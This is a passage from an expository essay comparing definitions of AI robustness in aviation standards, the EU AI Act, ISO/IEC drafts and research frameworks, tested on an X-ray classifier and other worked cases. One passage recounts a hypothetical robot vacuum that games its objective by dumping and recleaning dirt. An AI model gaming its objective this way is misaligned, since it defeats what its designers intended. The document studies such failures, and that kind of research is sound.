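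### What aviation keeps apart

Aviation is already in the section of the annex where the Commission wants to move medical devices, so aircraft makers mainly follow aviation rules. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, defines robustness as the extent to which software continues to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. This is close to the IEEE's definition for software in general. Besides testing with normal inputs, developers have to run robustness tests, which typically use values outside the permitted range, corrupted data or a calculation that takes too long.

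If the X-ray company used this approach, it would test the classifier on files with missing rows or impossible brightness values. A new X-ray machine would not count as abnormal, because its files are valid. The classifier could pass all these tests and still miss most of the patients X-rayed on that machine.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that learned components don't fit the older standards because their behavior is determined mostly by data, whereas that of ordinary software is determined by instructions. The paper, whose contributors included engineers from Airbus, Thales and Renault, treats robustness and resilience as separate challenges and discusses the system as a whole only under resilience. Article 15 of the EU AI Act describes robustness largely in terms of resilience, so a company that treated the two separately would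 have to combine them to comply.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes further distinctions in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under "all foreseeable conditions". This is a demanding standard, but unlike "any circumstances" it is not impossible by definition. The paper then asks for separate evidence of three properties:

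- The learning algorithm is stable if small changes to the training data produce much the same network.
- The trained model is stable if small changes to an input produce much the same output.
- The model is robust in adverse conditions if it copes with unusual or extreme inputs.

Suppose the X-ray company trains its classifier twice, replacing 1% of the training images the second time. Both versions give steady answers on noisy X-rays, but they give different results for 8% of patients. The learning algorithm is therefore not stable against small changes in its training data. For a hospital, this means a routine update could change the results for many patients, even though both versions passed the same noise test.

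### One classifier, several verdicts

The wording of these texts suggests which fields their ideas came from. DO-178C comes from software engineering, and Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series from formal methods. The redundancy and fail-safe plans in Article 15 are familiar from safety engineering, while its list of attacks comes from research on machine learning security. The NIST framework uses "generalizability" as another word for robustness, as machine learning researchers often do. EASA's first property resembles the idea in statistics that changing a few observations should not alter a result. Control theory has had less influence. The ISO/IEC draft includes reachability, which concerns whether a system acting in a loop can enter certain states, but this does not measure how much error in a nominal model the system can tolerate.

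These texts have different origins, so they can lead to different verdicts on the same product. Suppose the classifier detects 92% of tuberculosis cases under normal conditions, 90% when the images are noisy, 85% with a new machine and 5% when an attacker alters the images. It rejects corrupted files without crashing. The company allows detection to fall by at most three points for noise and five for a new machine.

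| Text | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC draft, noisy images | Drop of 2 points | Passes |
| ISO/IEC draft, new machine | Drop of 7 points | Fails |
| "Any circumstances", read literally | Any failure at all | Fails, as every classifier would |
| "A variety of circumstances" | Similar results with noisy images and at several hospitals | Arguably passes |
| Article 15, errors and faults | Drop of 7 points with a new machine | Unclear, but worse if training on more machines would have prevented it |
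| Article 15, attacks | Detection of 5% after an attack | Unclear, depends on the risk |
| DO-178C, corrupted files | Rejected without a crash | Passes this part |

A legal test of security against attacks can give a very different result from a technical one. Article 15 requires security measures that suit the circumstances and risks. If the hospital protects its images so well that outsiders can't alter them, the company could argue that it has met this duty, even though the network itself has almost no resistance to attack. A deep learning researcher would test the network without that protection and call it fragile.

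To handle images from the new machine, the company could also leave the network unchanged and add a detector that sends unfamiliar images to a radiologist. The ISO/IEC draft accepts such organizational measures and allows the company to test the detector instead of the network, and Article 15 permits fail-safe plans. The network would still miss 15% of cases if it had to classify those images itself. In a hospital where 30% of the X-rays came from the new machine, staff would have to classify that 30% without the network's help.

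## Attempts at one definition, tested on the same cases

The verdict on the X-ray classifier varied because each standard or law defined robustness in its own way. Researchers have tried to unify these meanings by listing them in research agendas, analyzing the concept, writing mathematical definitions and surveying how people use the word. This section tests these attempts on five cases from earlier sections: the median's breakdown point, Doyle's fragile control loop, a (1, 1)-supermodel, an arbiter whose clients break its assumptions, and an adversarial image.

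### Doing what people want

The broadest meaning comes from Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an article that first appeared in 2015. They wanted AI to be "robust in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed", so that AI systems do what people want. They divided the technical work into four areas:

- Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties.
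- Validity means making sure that a system that meets its formal requirements doesn't also do something unwanted.
- Security means preventing unauthorized people from manipulating the system.
- Control means that people can still intervene once the system is running, and fix it if they built it wrong.

Control here means a person taking over from an automated car. It has little to do with the stability margins of control theory.

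Russell and colleagues state a verification theorem in the form used in formal methods, which is that if the environment satisfies the assumptions, the behavior satisfies the requirements. A verified system can still behave badly if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. They illustrate a wrong requirement with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt repeatedly.

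Most other definitions would not count this as a failure of robustness, because the robot does it under ordinary conditions and there is no perturbation to specify. The agenda does count it, so its definition also covers plain mistakes in a specification.

The agenda also notes that engineers verify ordinary software against a known machine, whereas a robot's designer only partly knows its environment. It suggests proving that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. This would be a weak guarantee for an expert system, because MYCIN's fatal advice about cholera arguably followed correctly from its rules.

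Some of the five cases fit under the agenda's headings. The adversarial image belongs under security. The arbiter's broken assumption belongs under validity, as does Doyle's loop, where the assumption about the actuator is false. The breakdown point doesn't fit obviously under any heading, and repairing a plan fits under control only if a person does it. None of the headings comes with a measure, so the agenda can't be used to decide which of two systems is more robust.

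An open letter supporting these priorities had nearly 7,000 signatures when the printed version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), went to press, and the total later passed 8,000. The phrase "robust and beneficial" also appears in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017). People who signed the letter supported the research it describes, but they may still use "robust" in another sense in their own papers.

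### Known and unknown unknowns

The machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich gave a narrower account in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), his presidential address to the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. He lists five things that a system in a high-stakes setting must withstand: operator mistakes, badly specified goals, cyberattacks, errors in its model of the world, and aspects of the world that the model leaves out.

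He concentrated on the last two. A "known unknown" is something the system represents as uncertain, such as a robot's exact position. An "unknown unknown" is missing from its model. A designer can list many conditions for starting a car, including fuel and a charged battery, but will probably forget that the tailpipe must not have a potato in it. Even if a complete model were possible, learning it would take an enormous amount of data.

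Dietterich collected eight ideas from AI research, four for known unknowns and four for unknown unknowns. The first four are robust optimization, regularization, risk-sensitive objectives and robust inference, which includes reasoning with sets of probability distributions. All four involve an imaginary opponent with limited power. Without that limit, the opponent can create a worst case so bad that the robust solution is very poor.

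The link is least obvious for risk-sensitive objectives. One example is conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. Suppose one conservation plan has a 90% chance of leaving 1,000 animals and a 10% chance of leaving none, while another always leaves 700. The first has the better average, 900, but its worst 10% of outcomes average zero, so a cautious planner chooses the second. Dietterich reports a theorem by Chow and colleagues that this caution also protects against errors in the probabilities. If an opponent can make any course of events up to ten times as likely, it can raise the first plan's chance of extinction from 10% to 100%, so the planner should again choose the second.

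The four ideas for unknown unknowns are more varied:

- Detect when the model no longer applies.
- Learn causes instead of correlations, because causal knowledge transfers better to new situations.
- Combine several methods, so that one can succeed where another fails.
- Expand the model, as Lenat tried to do with Cyc.

Combining methods worked well for SATzilla, a program that chooses among several solvers for logical formulas. It solved 92% of 1,490 problems within 20 minutes each, while the best single solver solved 80%. But a program can check whether a solution satisfies a formula, and there is no similar check for which of several image classifiers has labeled a photograph correctly.

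Detecting unfamiliar inputs has been harder. Dietterich's group trained a classifier on 54 kinds of freshwater insects, but real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the classifier gave each of these one of the 54 labels. When the researchers tried rejecting pictures that the classifier labeled with low confidence, they rejected at least 20% of the known insects and accepted at least 20% of the new objects.

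Dietterich's progress report in *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) includes a test with 80 known classes of pictures and 20 new ones. Two detectors based on distance from the training data did no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 51% and 44%. A simple rule that treats a picture as new if the network gives no class a high score reached 72%. The rule works because new objects lack familiar features, so an elephant with wings would still pass as an elephant. Dietterich thought that foundation models, which are trained on very broad data, had greatly improved the features available for such tests, but warned that the models' knowledge might be unreliable.

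Whether a danger is a known unknown or an unknown unknown depends on what the designer knows, so it can move from one category to the other while the system stays the same. Imperceptible changes to images were an unknown unknown for most developers of image classifiers before 2013, and are now a standard perturbation set. But no worst-case claim can cover the remaining unknown unknowns, because nobody can specify which changes the claim would include.

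The 2024 report also describes engineered systems as "robust yet fragile", citing work by Jean Carlson and John Doyle. Engineers protect a design against the hazards they know, then make it as cheap and light as possible. This leaves little margin, so a small unforeseen change can cause a new kind of failure. Dietterich proposes keeping the design process on standby so that engineers can quickly revise the design.

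### A target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance

As philosophers of science, Freiesleben and Grote first asked why machine learning researchers use "robustness" in so many ways. They considered three explanations:

- People have different purposes. The maker of a self-driving car worries about attacks, while an epidemiologist worries that a forecast will change people's behavior and so make itself wrong.
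- The word covers several unrelated things.
- The word is unnecessary, because generalization, extrapolation or uncertainty already describes what people mean.

They accept the first and reject the other two. They also mention, but do not pursue, the sociological explanation that machine learning conferences reward work on narrow, practical problems more than general theory.

Their case against the second explanation is a definition that fits many uses of the word. A target *T* is robust to a modifier *M* if

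*d*(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ *α* for every *m* in *D*.

Here the modifier *M* is the thing that changes, such as the noise in a picture, and do(*M* = *m*) means setting it to the value *m*. The distance *d* measures how far the target then is from its original value, and *α* is the tolerance. The domain *D* is the perturbation set, which contains the changes that the claim covers. If the temperature network in the heated room reads 20.0 °C and the tolerance is one degree, a single noise pattern in *D* that moves the reading to 21.5 °C means the network is not robust.

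The target can be almost anything, including the explanation of a network's answer. Researchers found that some methods for highlighting the important parts of a picture gave much the same result whichever network they were meant to explain. These explanations are robust to a change of network, but this is a defect because we can learn little about a network from an explanation that fits every network.

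Freiesleben and Grote reject the third explanation by comparing robustness with each of its possible replacements. Generalization, in the usual sense, concerns new data from the same source, so it doesn't cover a changed environment. Extrapolation assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, so it doesn't cover cases like COVID-19, where a dry cough became a weaker sign of the disease as the virus mutated. Uncertainty estimates give less weight to unlikely events, whereas any counterexample in the domain, however unlikely, refutes a robustness claim.

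The last point makes their definition a worst-case one, although many researchers also use "robustness" for the average case. The formula can cover that use if the target is average accuracy and a whole distribution of noise counts as one change.

Freiesleben and Grote let the user choose the domain and tolerance. They argue that a universal domain makes no sense, because every model performs worse on some data. They designed the account for machine learning and suggest only that it might be partly useful elsewhere. Its components closely resemble the system, property, perturbations and measure that Alderson and Doyle required in 2010.

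### Four mathematical frameworks

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, started from the standard question of formal verification: does a system, working in a certain environment, satisfy its specification? They treated the network as the system, the attacker as the environment and robustness as the specification. The network fails at an input *x* if there is an altered input *x*\* that

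- belongs to the set of permitted inputs,
- is no further than *α* from *x*, and
- changes the network's behavior by at least *β*.

This makes attacks easy to compare. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest *α*, while Mądry and colleagues fixed the permitted changes and looked for the largest *β*. Biggio and Roli had complained that people confused these two aims. Dreossi and colleagues also let the specification cover a larger system. If the specification is that a car must not crash, a misread picture counts as a failure only if the car then crashes.

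Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, used probabilities instead. For each input *x*, they define *ρ*(*x*) as the probability that a random alteration leaves the classifier's label unchanged. They then apply a function *H* to this probability and take a weighted total over all inputs. If *H* leaves *ρ*(*x*) as it is, the result is an average-case score. If *H* is 1 when *ρ*(*x*) is 1, and 0 otherwise, the result is a strict score that counts only inputs whose label never changes. For three equally weighted pictures with probabilities of 1, 0.99 and 0.5, the average-case score is 0.83 and the strict score is 0.33.

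The framework keeps robustness separate from accuracy, so an X-ray classifier that calls every patient healthy gets the highest possible robustness score. Tibo and colleagues deliberately accept this result and connect the two properties with a theorem. For example, if a classifier is right about 95% of inputs, alterations change the correct label of at most 1%, and the classifier's own label changes for 4%, its accuracy on altered inputs is at least 95 − 1 − 4 = 90%. Freiesleben and Grote agree that the concepts differ, but see little point in analyzing the robustness of a model that already performs badly.

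*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* defines three properties, including robustness and sensitivity. A system is robust if the relation between its inputs and outputs is exactly the same in any two circumstances within stated ranges. It is sensitive if the relation changes by roughly a stated amount when a circumstance that matters changes. For example, a car may need to change its decision when a child on the sidewalk behaves slightly differently. Sensitivity needs a separate requirement because a stuck thermometer would do well under a definition based only on staying the same.

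The third property, stability, applies to systems with memory. After a disturbance, the change in the input-output relation from one step to the next must never grow. The paper models this condition on Lyapunov's method. However, a Lyapunov function usually measures how far a system is from the state where it should settle, while this condition compares only successive steps. Suppose a network's slightly noisy temperature readings drift upward by 0.1 °C at every step. The change per step never grows, so the system counts as stable even though its readings eventually become useless.

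The widest of the four frameworks is by Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, who wanted one theory for statistics, optimization, signal processing and machine learning. They describe performance by a cost *h*(*ξ*), where *ξ* is an uncertain factor with the true value *ξ*₀. An object is (*ε*, *l*, *t*)-robust if

- |*h*(*ξ*) − *h*(*ξ*₀)| ≤ *lε* whenever *ξ* is within *ε* of *ξ*₀, and
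- *h*(*ξ*) ≤ *t* for every *ξ* in the perturbation set.

Suppose *h* is a radar's error in locating an aircraft, and *ξ* is the position where engineers installed the radar. With *l* = 3, installing the radar up to two meters out of place can change the error by at most six meters. The second condition limits the error itself. A radar that is always 50 meters off satisfies the first condition but fails the second if *t* is ten meters. The classifier that calls everyone healthy would fail in the same way if *h* counted its mistakes.

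Wang and colleagues also explain why statisticians and engineers use different conditions. A statistician doesn't want bad data to move an estimate in either direction, so the first condition applies to both increases and decreases. An engineer welcomes a lower cost, so the engineer's condition can ignore decreases and limit only increases. The best decision under this one-sided condition is the solution of the min-max problem used in robust optimization. In practice nobody knows *ξ*₀, so engineers center the perturbation set on an estimate. The set still contains *ξ*₀ if the estimate is within *ε* of it, so the guarantee depends on choosing a large enough *ε*.

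### From 35,800 papers to 380

A survey could in principle find the common meaning of robustness by looking at how people use the word. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, ran 156 searches in four databases and found 35,800 distinct papers from 2012 to 2022. They read the abstracts and kept 1,800 papers, which they then narrowed to 560 for analysis and 380 for discussion.

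At the stage that removed about 95% of the papers, the survey excluded work that required specialist knowledge of another field and work whose notion of robustness was unrelated to machine learning. It gave signal processing as an example, one of the fields that Wang and colleagues later tried to include. Its starting date also ruled out the founding papers on robust statistics, control and supermodels. The survey can therefore show how machine learning researchers used the word in one decade, but not whether the older fields shared a meaning with them.

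Even within these limits, Tocchetti and colleagues found robustness "ill-defined". Many definitions rely on "performance", which could mean accuracy, precision, running time or robustness itself.

Under their general definition, a model is robust if its performance is insensitive to miscalculations of its parameters. But the two main branches they then describe concern attacks on the input and natural changes to it, such as noise in dim light. A network can mislabel an adversarial image even if every parameter has exactly the value training gave it. They define robustness to attacks separately, so their general definition doesn't cover one of the two branches.

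### The five cases

The table shows which cases each definition can express. "Yes" means the definition can express the claim correctly, given a suitable target and perturbation set.

| Definition | Breakdown point | Doyle's loop | (1, 1)-supermodel | Broken assumption | Adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freiesleben and Grote | Yes, with a finite tolerance | Yes, if stability is the target | Only if the target is repairability | Yes, for a limited number of violations | Yes |
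| Dreossi and colleagues, general scheme | Yes, if the dataset is the input | Yes | Yes, if the system includes a repairer | Yes, if the environment includes the violation | Yes |
| Tibo and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the ranges include the attack |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not without counting repairs as a cost | Yes, if the set includes the violation | Yes |
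| Tocchetti and colleagues, general definition | No | Yes | No | No | Only by a separate definition |

Under Freiesleben and Grote's formula, with a tolerance of one hour, the median of Hampel's sleep data is robust to three bad values out of ten but not to four. The breakdown point of 50% doesn't show this limit.

For a whole distribution, Wang and colleagues' constant *l* shows how the error grows. If all the bad data lie far to one side of a bell curve, the required *l* rises from about 1.3 at 1% contamination to 2.4 at 40%. At 50%, no finite *l* is large enough.

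Whether Wang and colleagues' definition detects the instability in Doyle's loop depends on the choice of target, *h*. With both gains equal to 20 and an actuator 0.3% too strong, the loop is unstable, but if time is measured in seconds, the error eventually takes more than two minutes to double. The definition could therefore miss the instability if *h* is the size of the error after ten seconds. It detects the instability if *h* is the long-run cost, which is infinite for an unstable loop.

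The definition inspired by control theory does worse. Doyle's controller responds to the same measurements in the same way regardless of the actuator's strength. If the controller is the system, its input-output relation never changes, so it counts as perfectly robust even when the loop goes unstable. If the system is the whole loop, any change in the actuator's strength changes the relation, so the system is never robust. Neither choice gives the margin that a control engineer wants. The paper notes that controllers influence their surroundings, whereas most AI systems are only exposed to theirs.

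By contrast, the survey's general definition fits Doyle's loop surprisingly well if "model" is used in the control engineer's sense. The actuator's assumed strength is then one of the model's parameters.

A fixed tolerance fits the arbiter poorly, because even the best arbiter leaves one request unanswered for each double request. No single tolerance covers every possible number of double requests. Wang and colleagues' first condition fits better. If *h* counts unanswered requests and distance counts double requests, *l* plays the same role as *k* in Bloem and colleagues' definition.

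### A plan that breaks and is then repaired

Most of these definitions describe something that stays steady, but a (1, 1)-supermodel only has to be repairable. If pump *p* or pump *q* must run, and only *p* is running, the plan stops working when *p* fails and works again once somebody starts *q*.

Whether this counts as "staying stable" depends on the target:

- If the target is the list of running pumps, the failure and the repair together change two entries, so the tolerance must be at least two. But a list with both pumps off differs in only one entry and would also pass.
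- If the target is that at least one pump runs at every moment, the plan fails as soon as *p* stops.
- If the target is that one further change can always restore a working plan, it holds throughout.

Only the last choice matches what Ginsberg and colleagues meant. It guarantees only that a small repair exists, and someone must still find it and carry it out in time. The plan is still a (1, 1)-supermodel even if *q* takes ten minutes to start and the machine overheats in five. A complete claim would also need a tolerance for the length of the interruption.

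Wang and colleagues would probably not call this robustness. They reserve the word for a fixed decision that works well enough in every case, and use "adaptivity" when the decision changes in response to new information. For example, a driver who always goes slowly in fog is robust, while one who adjusts the fog lights to the visibility is adaptive. Their formula could still express the supermodel if *h* is defined as the number of further changes needed for a repair, or as infinite when no repair exists. For the supermodel, *h* never exceeds 1 after a single failure.

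The boundary between a fixed decision and a new one is hard to draw, because a decision can be a rule. A thermostat constantly changes the heater's power, but it follows a fixed rule, and control engineers call such a loop robust. A planner could likewise set in advance the rule "if an hour of heating is lost, use the next free hour". The room would be heated in the same hours as if a person had noticed the loss and made a new plan, but only the rule would count as a fixed decision.

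Other AI researchers include recovery in robustness. Dietterich opened his address with Marvin Minsky's remark that a person whose first attempt fails "will find some other way to proceed". The helicopter programmers' "post-failure robustness" also meant recovery.

It makes sense to keep the two abilities separate, because ranking plans by steadiness can give a different order from ranking them by repairability. The plan with both pumps running is steadier, but only the plan with one pump running can be repaired if both change. This is some evidence for the explanation that Freiesleben and Grote rejected, that "robustness" covers different things. It doesn't refute them, because they were writing about machine learning.

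### Does a definition for everything guide anyone?

The open letter's signatures are the clearest sign that people outside the original group took up one of these attempts, but the signatories endorsed an agenda, not a definition. Dietterich, whose address acknowledged a Future of Life Institute grant, returned to his own distinction in 2024. It is unclear how many other researchers use the remaining definitions. The three later mathematical frameworks each introduce a new definition instead of applying an earlier one. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical testing requires a domain, a perturbation and a threshold, much as Freiesleben and Grote do, but this similarity doesn't show that the draft drew on their paper.

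One objection is that a definition broad enough for all five cases can't guide work on any of them. If users may choose the perturbation set and the tolerance, almost anything counts as robust. Doyle's loop is robust to a 0.1% change in strength, and the image classifier that attacks reduced to 0% accuracy is robust to small enough changes in almost any picture. Both claims are true, so the general definition can't rule them out.

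A general definition also doesn't help anyone calculate an answer. The small-gain theorem gives control engineers a limit on the modeling error, and the method of Ginsberg and colleagues lets an ordinary solver find a repairable plan. Both depend on details that a general definition leaves out. Wang and colleagues derive a min-max problem from their definition, but solving it took special formulas in control theory and would take different methods for a neural network. The connections Dietterich describes, such as the one between caution and errors in probabilities, are more useful in practice because each is a theorem about a particular kind of problem.

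The objection is weaker for someone interpreting a claim than for someone designing a system. Suppose the maker of the X-ray classifier advertises it as robust. A hospital that asks for the target, the perturbation set and the tolerance might learn that detection falls by at most three points when the images are noisy. It would then know that the claim doesn't cover its new X-ray machine, and could ask for a separate test before buying.
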